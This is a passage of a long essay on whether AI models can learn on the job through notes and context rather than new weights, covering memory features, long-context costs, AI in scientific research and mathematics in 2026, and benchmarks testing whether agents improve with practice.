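When the assistant finishes a task, it writes short memories and longer documentation. The memories, such as "he cuts any sentence that praises the reader", go into the context window at the start of every session. The documentation, such as an account of how it produced a chart and what went wrong, stays on disk until it is needed for a task.

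A long task may fill the context window before it is finished, and the harness then has to compact the history. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*, Lambert said that regular users of Claude Code dread seeing 100,000 tokens of work become a bulleted list. Anything missing from the list is still on disk if the harness saved it, but the assistant needs a cue to look for it.

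The assistant can retrieve old material by searching for a word, or the harness can convert each stored passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and fetch the passages closest in meaning to the current question. Searching by meaning finds a passage about "subscriber losses" when the question is about "cancellations". Neither method helps much when the useful passage looks unrelated to the question.

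Some lessons are procedures, which the harness can store as reusable instructions. Claude Code calls these skills. A skill for publishing a post might list the steps in order and include a small program that checks the links. The assistant reads the skill only when it is about to publish, so the skill takes up almost no room in the context window the rest of the time. People wrote most of the early skills, which recalls Hou and colleagues' objection that the person is the one who learns in such cases.

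Notes also need maintenance, because they contradict each other and go out of date. Anthropic's *Memory and dreaming for self learning agents* (2026) presents a feature called dreaming, which checks an agent's memory and adds to it between sessions. If Lambert changed his mind about headlines in June, such a process could remove the rule the assistant wrote in March.

### Training a model to keep better notes

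Writing a good note is difficult. The model has to identify what it learned only in the current session, guess which parts a fresh copy of itself will need, and phrase them so that the copy understands. *Prosaic Continual Learning* attributes the poor quality of early memory features, which saved many irrelevant details, to this difficulty. Reading notes also takes skill. The essay describes a test in which the context included a stray note about apples. Claude ignored it, while the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 always brought it up.

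The essay proposes to train both skills with reinforcement learning. After a task, the model writes its notes. Fresh copies then attempt other tasks with those notes in hand, and the model's reward depends on how well the copies do, minus a charge for length. One way to write this is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i - \lambda\,|m|$$

where $r_i$ is the score on later task $i$, $|m|$ is the length of the notes in tokens and $\lambda$ is the charge per token. Suppose the copies average 0.60 without notes and the charge is 0.01 per thousand tokens. Notes of 2,000 tokens that raise the average to 0.70 earn a reward of 0.68, so they are worth writing. Notes of 20,000 tokens that raise it to 0.75 earn only 0.55, which is worse than having none.

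The essay suggests that about 89% of the later tasks should resemble the original task, 10% should be unrelated and 1% should be identical. The unrelated tasks teach the model to ignore a note when it doesn't apply. Lambert described a similar scheme on the podcast, in which compaction becomes an action the model can choose and training rewards it for keeping its scores high with the shortest possible history. He was sure people were already working on it. The essay's version was only a sketch, which its author had not tested.

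This training happens before release, so the weights can still be frozen afterward. Steven Byrnes would say that it can't teach a frozen model to learn the way a person does. But the essay aims only for notes that improve the next session, and a developer can measure whether they do.

### Six months of work in a million tokens

Lambert's archive of 500,000 tokens fills half of a one-million-token context window. Suppose the assistant also produces 50,000 tokens of drafts, edits and messages each working day. The other half would fill up in ten working days. After 125 working days, or about six months, the assistant would have produced 6.25 million tokens, more than six times the window's capacity.

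A larger window only takes longer to fill. With the archive in place and 50,000 tokens added each working day, a window of two million tokens lasts 30 working days and a window of five million lasts 90. That daily total is not high, since Epoch AI estimates that a person's reading and thinking at work come to about 100,000 tokens a day.

So the assistant has to summarise most of its record, retrieve parts of it when needed, or lose them. If it summarises each day in 1,000 tokens, six months of summaries take up 125,000 tokens, which fit beside the archive and leave 375,000 tokens for the current work. But the summaries contain only 2% as much text as the original record. The details they omit are useful only if a search finds the right passage when the assistant needs it.

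*Prosaic Continual Learning* does a similar calculation with different assumptions. It reserves half of a one-million-token window for the current task and has the model write 10,000 tokens of permanent memories a day, which would fill the other half in 50 days. By then, according to the essay, the developer may have released a better model, which would inherit the notes and compress them further. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days. The notes would carry lessons specific to each job from one model to the next, while any increase in general intelligence would come from the developer's ordinary training.

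### What notes leave out

Patel complained that after compaction, Claude Code undid an optimization because the summary had left out the reason for it. Mowshowitz suggested putting the reason in a code comment beside the line it explains, so that the model would read it whenever it was about to change that line. This helps when somebody realises at the time that a reason matters. It doesn't help with details that seem trivial at first but turn out to matter months later, so a system should keep the full record as well as the summary.

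Tacit skill is a harder problem. Aubakirova and Bornstein (2026), in *Why We Need Continual Learning*, give the example of a radiologist who can recognise the visual texture that distinguishes a tumour from a harmless mark on a medical scan without being able to describe it. Both work for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and their essay surveys start-ups trying to solve the problem. They accept that context works well for much else, such as Cursor's coding agents, which stayed coherent through hours of work because the company chose carefully what to put in the context and when to summarise.

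Aubakirova and Bornstein also argue that an infinite filing cabinet that could find any fact instantly would not have learned anything, because nothing forced it to compress its contents. A model can't store every example during training, so it has to find the patterns they share, which it can then apply to new cases. On their account, developers stop this process when they release the model and replace it with storage.

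But notes compress experience too. If the newsletter assistant looks at forty posts and writes "posts that open with a chart get more readers", it has found a pattern it can apply to the forty-first. Penalizing length pushes it to write more notes of this kind and fewer lists of facts. Aubakirova and Bornstein acknowledge that harnesses compress context, and they want models to learn to do it themselves. Lambert's trained compaction would do that, but it would produce text instead of new weights.

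Defenders of context also have several replies about tacit skill. Epoch AI points out that a context window can hold images and sound, so an assistant could keep the scans themselves rather than only a description of them. A developer could also optimise the numbers that a transformer stores for its context, since those numbers may hold things that words can't. A model could find connections in recent experience while idle. Epoch AI presents these as possibilities and says their success depends on more than the size of the window.

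Mowshowitz replied to the saxophone analogy that, with enough attempts and the right equipment, he could write a program that made a robot play the instrument almost perfectly. A tool can contain a skill that no written advice could convey. Users of a frozen model can also run it from the same starting state as many times as they like, which the saxophone teacher can't do with a student.

Whether examples in the context are enough probably depends mostly on whether the model already has the skill. A few of Lambert's posts may be enough to bring out dry, compressed prose if the model can already write it, but a handful of examples may not be enough to teach it to read a kind of scan it has never learned to read. Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, made a similar distinction on the podcast with Lambert, saying that memory in the context mostly conveys preferences and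 style and "doesn't unlock new capabilities".

Research comparing learning in context with learning through training partly supports both sides. Dorovatas and Aljundi (2026) cite evidence that models generalise better from a few examples in context than from training on the same examples, but they also say that relying on context alone has significant limitations. In Engram's tests, training improved a model that already had notes, which suggests that notes alone do not bring out all of a model's ability.

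In April 2026, Aubakirova and Bornstein also asked whether real discovery requires new weights, which they called an open empirical question. Their example was Andrew Wiles, who had to invent new techniques to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, so searching the existing literature would not have been enough. Tacit skill is a stronger example for their case, given what frozen models achieved in mathematics later that year.

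### What long contexts cost

Everything in the context window uses computation and memory. The number of comparisons in attention grows with the square of the text's length, so reading the newsletter assistant's 6.25 million tokens at once would take about 39 times as many comparisons as reading one million.

A transformer stores its record of the context as a set of numbers called the KV cache, which also takes up memory. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay in which Patel argued for learning through the weights, the cache takes up 320 kilobytes per token for Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024. One million tokens would need 320 gigabytes, while the model's weights take up 140 gigabytes. Six months of work would need about 2,000 gigabytes. By these figures, a full context window is far larger than one of the small adapters described earlier, although opponents of personalised weights say that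 separate weights for every user would be too expensive.

Engineers have reduced the computation this takes in several ways. Prompt caching saves the numbers computed in earlier steps, so an agent taking its hundredth step doesn't have to process the first ninety-nine again. Willison (2026) quotes a statement that prompt caching makes long-running products like Claude Code feasible. Caching doesn't reduce the memory that the stored numbers take up, and it works only while the beginning of the text stays the same. If a harness rewrites the history, the model has to process the new version.

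Other methods reduce how much of the text the model attends to. Raschka described DeepSeek-V3.2, in which a small, fast component selects the tokens that matter and the model applies full attention only to those. Some designs replace many of the attention layers with layers that keep a fixed-size summary, which takes less compute but loses more detail as the text grows. A recursive language model splits a long task into parts and gives each part to a new call with its own context window, without changing the model's architecture. This saves memory and can improve accuracy.

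One of the more promising methods, TTT-E2E, belongs partly to both sides of the debate. It compresses what a model reads into its weights as it reads. NVIDIA reports that, in tests on models with three billion weights, it was the first method to show "a sign of life" on both error and speed as the context grew. If it also works in much larger models, the best way to provide long context may be to have the model learn it in its weights.

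A model can also lose track of its task long before its context window is full. In Vending-Bench, a simulation cited by Epoch AI in which a model runs a vending machine business, models sometimes strayed from the task and lost large sums with plenty of room left in the window. In a long conversation, a model can keep returning to earlier mistakes until the user gives up and starts a new one. Aubakirova and Bornstein wrote that agents often fail after 20 to 100 steps because they lose track of what they are doing.

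This weakness seems to come at least partly from training, so developers can reduce it. Dario Amodei told Patel that quality may drop when a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. Lambert recalled that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a minor update, raised scores on long-context tests from around 30% to around 70%. But by his rule of thumb, doubling the length of the training texts takes about twice the computing power, and he noted that few documents of 100,000 tokens exist.

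Context windows have not grown as fast as optimists hoped. Epoch AI wrote that context lengths had been increasing 30-fold a year, and that even a fraction of that pace would soon have large effects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a window of one million tokens, which at the full pace would have grown to 30 million within a year. Lambert, more cautious, predicted in early 2026 that windows would reach two million or perhaps five million tokens by the end of the year, and thought 100 million would take a true breakthrough. Several models are now at one to two million, the bottom of his range. Cost is one reason. Google DeepMind had a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that could take in ten million tokens, but decided not to release it because it was too expensive to run.

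*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* uses much the same aeroplane analogy as Lambert, then lists computation, memory and the difficulty of finding the right information as the limits on context windows. More money can buy computation and memory, but the newsletter assistant would still have to find the right passage among six million tokens.

### Lambert's forecasts so far

Lambert expected better ways of managing a person's information to exist in 2026. He thought the companies would need until 2027 to learn to use that information well enough for in-context learning to feel like rapid adaptation.

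The forecast for 2026 has largely come true in terms of features. In May, Anthropic added dreaming to Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents. OpenAI released a third generation of ChatGPT's memory, and Claude Code now writes its own notes on users' preferences. Lambert noticed improvements in his own work. In a March Interconnects post on GPT 5.4, he listed "better context management" among the model's strengths, along with speed and better coding.

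His later work also shows how much of the adapting people still do. On the podcast in early 2026, he said that many people didn't give models the documents that would help them. In the subtitle of his January post *Get Good at Agents*, Lambert wrote that the tools have become so powerful that people need to change how they scope and manage their work. *Some ideas for what comes next* (2026), published by Interconnects in May, again described work as changing quickly and linked what might come next to new levels of model capability. A newsletter writer who has learned to brief an agent well gets better results, but that doesn't mean the agent has learned how the newsletter works.

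The forecast for 2027 is still unresolved, and Patel imagined a rival scenario in his June 2026 essay. At the end of 2027, an AI works beside someone for a week, the user gives it a thumbs up, and the developer trains what it learned into the base model. Patel also used "dreaming" to mean something more ambitious than Anthropic's feature, with a model building simulations of its job and changing its weights by practising in them. At the time, he knew of Anthropic's feature only from leaked code, and he guessed that it would mostly consist of a model writing files for itself.

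## The argument for connecting existing models to scientists and communities

Notes and retrieval can help a model only if somebody has recorded the relevant information in a form it can use, and in much of science nobody has. Channing and Ghosh (2025) argue in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* that the main limits on AI in research are often social and institutional, and that better algorithms alone won't remove them. Both work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared models and datasets, so the remedies they propose would suit their employer.

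By their account, AI suits a scientific problem when researchers have plenty of systematically collected data, an agreed measure of success, a good idea of where errors come from and experiments they can repeat. A simulator that supplies extra examples also helps. When these things are missing, somebody has to create them first, and universities give little credit for that work when they hire and promote.

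### Data that nobody can combine

They cite the Cancer Imaging Archive, a collection of data for cancer research. Harmonising nine of its files, which means making their entries comparable, took 329.5 hours over six months, or almost 37 hours a file. Only 41 fields were common to three or more of the files.

One hospital might record a patient's age at diagnosis, another the patient's date of birth and the date of a scan, and a third only an age band. Someone has to notice that all of these describe age, convert them to a common form and decide how to handle the age band. A later project with different files has to do this work again.

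The work is worthwhile because single studies are small. A typical cancer genomics study might measure 10,000 genes in 100 patients, according to Channing and Ghosh. Even if none of the genes affected the disease, a researcher who tested each one at the usual 5% threshold would expect about 500 to look relevant by chance. Only about 25 of the 500 would pass the same test in a second study of different patients. But the researcher can't run that check if the two studies recorded patient data in incompatible ways.

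Today's language models could probably do much of this work, since they are good at matching column names and writing conversion programs. If so, some of the 329.5 hours reflect a failure to use existing models. But a model can't recover a measurement that no hospital recorded or make a laboratory share its files.

Researchers in different fields also misunderstand each other. A biologist studying protein folding wants to know which interactions keep a protein stable so that she can design a useful mutation. Her machine learning collaborator may consider the job finished when the model sets a benchmark record. Channing and Ghosh describe a rainfall model that could score very well by memorising the seasons in its training data. A climate scientist would reject it because it would fail as soon as the climate shifted.

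### Why a dataset can outlast the models trained on it

The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven protein structures. It now holds more than 230,000, and people download files from it ten million times a day. Channing and Ghosh credit its success to a standard format, expert curation, open access and steady funding.

A structure in the data bank describes a protein independently of any program, so developers can train a better kind of network on the same structures. But nobody can reliably reconstruct the measurements from an old model's weights. Channing and Ghosh think data probably stays useful "orders of magnitude longer" than models, most of which are soon replaced by slightly better versions. This is only their estimate, but the data bank has already outlasted several generations of prediction methods.

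The field also had a good test in CASP, a contest that John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis started in 1994. Every two years, groups predict protein structures before the experimental answers are released, so they can't tune their models to those answers. DeepMind's AlphaFold made its breakthrough at the 2020 contest, and the work won a Nobel Prize in 2024. Channing and Ghosh argue that even a sophisticated network would have struggled to demonstrate progress without CASP's two decades of preparation.

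This history, the best example of what shared data can do, also supports the case for new architectures. Competitors had the data bank and the contest for 26 years, and the breakthrough came when DeepMind built a new, specialised network. Channing and Ghosh partly accept this case. They write that problems with many variables and few samples need designs beyond current transformers, and they cite networks built around the spatial structure of molecules, which predicted the activity of catalysts 20% better than traditional methods. They add that new architectures won't be enough by themselves.

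### Training, access and adoption

People benefit from a good dataset only if they know how to use it. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools, up from 37% the year before. Only 27% thought they had adequate training. Among American respondents, 22% expected the tools to improve the quality of their work.

One response is to train people who can work in both AI and a science. The Schmidt AI in Science fellowships support about 160 postdoctoral researchers a year at nine universities and give each fellow mentors in both fields. Channing and Ghosh report that early outcomes have been better for dedicated posts like these than for ad hoc partnerships. They also want funders to pay for simple data standards. Biologists designed a format for gene-expression data, MAGE-ML, but found it too complicated to use and replaced it with a spreadsheet.

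Computing power is another obstacle. Only 5% of Africa's AI researchers have enough of it for complex tasks, and an experiment that takes 30 minutes in a G7 country can take African researchers six days. Free access to a chatbot only partly closes this gap. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) describes a programme that gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free use of the company's best ChatGPT models. That will help them read, write and program, but a group that wants to train a model on its own data still needs computing power.

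Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) makes a similar case to governments and science funders. It asks for datasets that AI agents can use, wider access to the agents and help for peer review. But it treats finding a way to check all the ideas the agents produce as more urgent.

### More ideas than laboratories can test

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, has the best data on that problem. It combines about 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Survey respondents reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they put most of that time back into research.

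About 41% of them also said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. A simple equation explains how time savings and a growing backlog can go together. If a laboratory has $g$ new ideas a month and can test $c$ of them, its backlog $B$ changes as

$$B_{t+1} = B_t + g - c$$

If a laboratory has ten ideas a month and can test eight, its backlog of untested ideas grows by two a month. If AI raises the number of ideas to 16 and testing capacity stays the same, the backlog grows by eight a month and the laboratory still gets eight results. It benefits only if it chooses better ideas to test from the larger pool.

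It is not known whether laboratories do choose better. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), Mihai Codreanu said his team had not looked at the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected that many were worth considering. About half of the researchers said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, but most also said it had broadened their agendas and given them more insights from other fields.

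For 44% of the researchers, the main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research during the previous two years. Materials science is an extreme case. Google DeepMind's GNoME system proposed 2.2 million new crystal structures, and Channing and Ghosh report that outside researchers have made 736 of them, or about one in 3,000. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, James Zou of Stanford University told Hall that laboratory automation is mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and is much harder for work with animals.

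Checking the AI's output also uses up some of the saved time. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it on checking. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of that time checking has a net saving of five and a quarter hours.

These are self-reported estimates from scientists recruited through online panels, which may over-represent heavy users. Still, people who like a tool have no obvious reason to exaggerate its side effects, so the growing backlog is probably real. It weakens the case that wider use of existing models will speed up science by itself, and also the case that better models will, unless the better models can get more out of each experiment. Better sample efficiency, which advocates of continual learning also want, would help with that.

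### A trial with a control group

*Using AI gives researchers a career boost* (Brown, 2026) reports an analysis of 42 million papers in which scientists who adopted AI published more, got more citations and advanced faster. Surveys can't establish whether AI caused such gains, because the adopters may have been ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories who would have published more anyway. The analysis also suggests that AI may be narrowing the range of questions that attract attention and funding.

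Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a randomised trial of social scientists who did not yet use coding agents. Starting in March 2026, the team recruited participants, gave 400 of them Claude Code free for two months, and surveyed them and a control group over six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers.

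Social science papers often take longer than six months, so extra papers may still appear. The two groups were also more alike than the design suggests, because members of the control group could use AI too:

| Used AI for | Given Claude Code | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | 34% | 25% |
| Analysis | 42% | 35% |
| Robustness checks | 39% | 28% |

Free access raised use by only 7 to 11 percentage points, and most people who received it did not use AI for any one of these tasks. A trial like this measures the effect of offering the tool, and the effect on people who use it could be much larger. The effect of the offer may be more relevant to policy, and it suggests that paying for access will do little unless something else persuades scientists to change how they work.

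Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had already chosen to use coding agents. They produced more research than non-users, and an automated grader rated their work higher in quality. The difference between these results and those of the randomised comparison is a good reason for caution about the findings from the 42 million papers.

Usage records show that adoption is still narrow. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on ChatGPT's free plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. Scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise.

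This may be a sign of unused ability, since the same models can also analyse data and write programs. It may also be that scientists have tried models on their hardest problems and found them inadequate. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) examined about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), scientists used Claude most where it already performed well, not on the problems they considered hardest. If the second explanation is right, better training for scientists won't raise use much, but better models will.

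### Two kinds of result in mathematics

Mathematicians don't need a laboratory, and a computer can check their proofs. Mathematics therefore avoids most of the obstacles that Channing and Ghosh describe, and in 2026 AI changed it faster than any other science. The year's results came about in different ways, and those differences matter for the choice between better models and better use of existing ones.

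In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. The best earlier method took time proportional to $n\,\alpha(n)$, where $n$ is the size of the network and $\alpha$ grows so slowly that it never exceeds 4 for any network anyone could build. The new algorithm removes the $\alpha$ factor without relying on random choices. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this had been a huge open problem for decades, and that his wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on it.

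Khanna and his co-authors used GPT-6.2 Astra, a publicly available model. Their result is evidence for a capability overhang, because an existing model solved a famous problem once somebody posed it and checked the answer. It is weaker evidence for close collaboration, because the three wrote that the AI had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They helped mostly at the end, when they verified the proof, simplified it and made it clearer.

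OpenAI's October 2026 release depended even less on experts. The company published 722 papers in 372 groups after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. If each group counts as one problem, the model made progress on about one in eleven. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

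According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, training began on 28 August, and by 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. These included the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids and carries a million-dollar prize. The model didn't need a specially built memory, introductions to specialists or guidance through a proof. A few weeks of training a better model did more for mathematics than any known programme to help mathematicians use an older one.

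On the same day in November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP. The result means that computing the permanent of a table of numbers takes far more additions and multiplications than computing its determinant, a similar-looking quantity. Aaronson thought the two proofs used similar techniques. The timing suggests that the strongest models in general had become able to prove the result, and that it didn't depend on one company's ties to mathematicians.

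These results favour better models, but not necessarily new architectures or continual learning, because a developer can also improve a model with more data, more computing power or better reinforcement learning. Three hours of work on one prompt also leaves little room for learning on the job. A fair test of better use against better models would run the public model on the same 4,000 problems, once with a single prompt and once with a specialist in charge, and compare both scores with the stronger model's.

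Experts had more to do after the October release than before it. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that certain optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for most of her career. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she calls the paper so badly written that "it's impossible to read it without AI help". She asked Astra for a clear statement of one key part, and it assembled one from claims all over the paper. Aaronson wrote at the time that almost none of the new proofs appeared to have been understood by any human yet, although a computer had checked the Unique Games proof.

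Better models mattered most in 2026 if the aim of mathematics is to know which statements are true. But if the aim is for people to understand why they are true, most of the work on those 722 papers still had to be done, and an expert with a public model was well placed to do it.

### Scientists who steer or adapt a model

In *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026), a guest post for Anthropic, the physicist Matthew Schwartz describes how he stopped struggling with Claude and let it look for problems that suited it. This led to BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations. Because similar calculations appear across science, Claude found links to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. At first many of these links were correct but of little scientific interest, so Schwartz brought in specialists who knew which questions mattered in their fields.

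This supports Channing and Ghosh's claim that AI is good at searching within a well-defined problem and poor at deciding what is worth searching for. However, Liao and colleagues found that academics exploring research directions often asked the AI to propose what to investigate, though they usually supplied their own idea when working on a specific question.

In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), climate scientists wrote a review of the evidence with an AI assistant and then answered a survey. All of them thought the AI had at least doubled their speed, and 31% put the gain at more than tenfold. They estimated that a comparable task would take 100 to more than 200 person-hours without it. The scientists still supplied most of the final report's content. None of them fully trusted the assistant, and 31% did not trust it at all. They made their estimates afterward, without a control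 group, and the wide range of reported speedups suggests that they were guessing.

Neither Schwartz nor the climate scientists had to change a model's weights. When a community does want to adapt a model to its own subject, shared data can greatly reduce how much each group needs to collect. Channing and Ghosh cite work in materials science in which a model reached 90% accuracy with 50 experimental samples, because developers had first trained it on 10 million simulated materials. One laboratory can produce 50 samples, but few could produce the simulations, so a field benefits when somebody makes them once and shares them.

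Language communities face a trade-off between teaching a model their language and preserving its English. Samsung's Llama models, for example, lost more English as they learned more Korean. A community that works only in its own language might accept that loss, but one that also needs the general abilities the model learned in English would have to use the more careful methods, which take more skill and computing power than many communities have.

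### Prediction without Newton's law

Connecting a model to good data may not be enough if the model learns the wrong thing from it. Channing and Ghosh illustrate this with an experiment on planetary orbits. A transformer predicted the paths of planets with high accuracy. But when researchers compared the forces it predicted with the real ones, they did not match Newton's law of gravitation:

$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

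Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of two bodies, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. If the distance halves, the force becomes four times as strong. A model can predict an orbit without using this law, because a planet repeats nearly the same ellipse and the model only has to continue the curve. Using the law would matter in an unfamiliar situation, such as when a passing star pulls the planet off course.

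Channing and Ghosh use the experiment to argue that accurate prediction is not the same as discovery, so scientists have to stay involved. Someone who wants new architectures could equally cite it as evidence that transformers take shortcuts. The experiment can't show which side is right, because the shortcuts might come from the network, the training objective or the data. A chatbot can also get the forces right by writing a program that applies Newton's law, which it learned from textbooks, but this works only for laws that somebody has already discovered.

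Shirley Ho, an astrophysicist who founded the research collaboration Polymathic AI, argues in *Building an AI Polymath* (2026) that language models handle the patterns in scientific writing well but cannot reason from first principles about physical phenomena. Specialised models such as AlphaFold represent one field in depth but can't connect it to others. She proposes a new kind of model, a single large one for all the natural sciences, trained on data from telescopes, medical scanners, pressure sensors and simulations as well as on text.

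OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result weakens her claim about reasoning, at least where the equations are already known. It doesn't affect her point about data, because proving a theorem about fluids doesn't require a model to interpret wind tunnel data.

Ho's case depends on transfer, meaning that what a model learns in one field makes it better in another. She describes a direct test. Train one model on field A and then on field B, train another on B alone with the same amount of computation, and compare their errors on B:

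$$T_{A \to B} = \text{error}_{B\text{ alone}} - \text{error}_{A\text{ then }B}$$

A positive $T$ means A helped. In small and some medium-sized tests, training on biological fluids or ocean simulations improved a model's work on aerodynamics and astrophysics. Ho doesn't say by how much. All of these subjects involve flowing matter, so transfer between them is much less surprising than transfer from, say, genetics to astronomy would be. Testing every pair would also take many experiments, since 20 fields form 380 ordered pairs, and pairwise tests wouldn't show what happens when a model learns from many fields at once.

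Ho is more optimistic about such a model finding real laws than the orbit experiment would suggest. She thinks recent large models show that a network can learn the laws of nature from enough data, without anyone building them in. She also wants researchers to check this by translating parts of a trained network into equations and comparing those with known physics. The orbit model failed a simpler version of that check.

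Ho agrees with Channing and Ghosh about what to do first. She compares scientific data to feudalism, with each field guarding its own formats, and calls for a shared Science Data Bank. Experts would start it, wider groups of scientists would add to it, and AI would eventually help to expand it. The new model she proposes would need this data bank, and existing models could use it straight away.

Scientists already combine general and specialised models. Codreanu and colleagues found that researchers use specialised models about as much as coding assistants, and that the two kinds do mostly different work. Language models help with analysis, programming and manuscripts, while specialised models make predictions and generate data within a field. A single model of the kind Ho wants would have to outperform that combination.

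## Tests of whether AI agents improve with practice

If notes and context can replace changes to the weights, a frozen model should improve at a task with practice. Lambert expects this to work well enough for many office jobs, while Patel thinks the model would always remain a beginner. During 2026, several groups tested this by giving long series of related tasks to agents, which are models whose harness lets them act as well as answer.

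To test whether an agent improves with practice, researchers have to compare an agent that has experience of the task with the same agent without it. A high score alone proves little, because a capable model may do well on its first attempt and learn nothing after that. Researchers make this comparison in very different ways, which explains much of the apparent conflict between their results.

### A board game played thirty times

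In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), agents played Earthborne Rangers, a card game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. The game is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised it, and it requires little spatial reasoning. The benchmark, EBR-bench, uses only the game's opening segment, which takes an experienced person two to four hours and offers 21 objectives.

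The agents had the rulebook, a card database and a map. They played the segment 10 or 30 times, could keep notes throughout, and knew that only the last fifth of their games would count. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 games and stayed far below the 20 objectives that one expert player reached. They scored a little higher than models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

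Their main weakness was tactical. Attacks in this game remove cards from the player's deck, a penalty called fatigue, and the day ends when the deck is empty. Epoch AI's figures fit a simple formula if one card leaves the deck each round in any case:

$$n = \frac{24}{1+f}$$

Here $n$ is the number of rounds in a day, 24 is the size of the deck and $f$ is the average fatigue, measured in cards lost per round. The expert kept $f$ to about 0.6, which allows 15 rounds. Random play loses 3.5 cards a round, which allows about five. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1 cards a round, so they had roughly half as many rounds as the expert to complete objectives.

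The agents also experimented very little. Players choose a deck from 32 broad types before each game, and the best deck might allow twice the score of the worst. Although practice games carried no penalty, every model used a single type in at least half of them, and some never tried another. The earlier models GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as Opus 4.8.

Epoch AI then gave the agents a guide with all the advice an experienced player could think of, but it helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, depending on the model. A later version, which recommended a particular deck and listed the steps to take, raised scores by more. The small gain from the first guide looked like Patel's saxophone lesson, in which no amount of written advice makes up for practice, but the larger gain from the later one shows that some of the expert's skill could be put into words.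 Part of the agents' problem was that they didn't write such advice for themselves.

### One overpowered card

The benchmark and its results have changed considerably since July. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a trial with 15 human players, two of whom dropped out early. Each player had up to ten games, and only the last two counted. Players earned a bonus for completing ten objectives, a threshold the organisers labelled "better than AI". The best player completed all 21 objectives.

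The same page introduces a better measure of learning. An agent plays ten games, and its score is the better of the last two. Another run of the same agent gets only two games and has to score as highly as it can at once. The learning score is the difference:

$$L = S_{10} - S_{2}$$

Both terms take the better of two games, so a lucky game helps both equally. In July the models' learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten games than with two in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three, so the July finding no longer holds for the newest models. More practice may not add much, however. Over the summer Epoch AI tried runs of 18 games but dropped them because the extra games had little effect.

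OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, produced a much bigger jump. According to Epoch AI's page of reports by Benjamin Ou, Astra got a perfect score in over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which let it avoid most of the fatigue and travel that make the game difficult. The best human player had used the same strategy. Earlier models had played the card without identifying what it could do.

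Epoch AI banned the card on 22 September, after checking that the ban made no significant difference to several other leading models. Discovering a winning trick is a legitimate way to learn a game, but it would count as learning from experience only if Astra found the trick by practising. A perfect score doesn't show whether Astra did that or spotted the trick in the card database before its first game.

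Because models kept repeating the same strategies, Epoch AI also built a multi-agent version, in which a head agent can direct up to four others. Those agents play separate games at the same time, and no agent can start a scored game until all the practice games are over. Epoch AI reports these runs separately from the main leaderboard, which covers single agents with the card banned. Since Astra's release, the best models have scored higher on average than the median human player and have occasionally matched the top human player.

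In an outside audit, Generality Labs found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled the notes with irrelevant anecdotes. It suggested forcing agents to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability it wants to measure, but it agreed that a better set-up might bring out more learning.

When the harness summarised GPT-5.5's history at 250,000 tokens instead of letting it nearly fill the context window, the model's score rose by 13.3 percentage points, or almost three objectives. The same change lowered Claude Fable 5's score by 11.9 points. It affected these two models' scores about as much as ten games of practice affected the scores of most of the leading models in October.

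### Twelve hours on one task

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research group Seed, found that agents improve steadily with experience. It tested them on 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Human experts spent an average of 57 hours on each task, and the agents had at least 12 hours.

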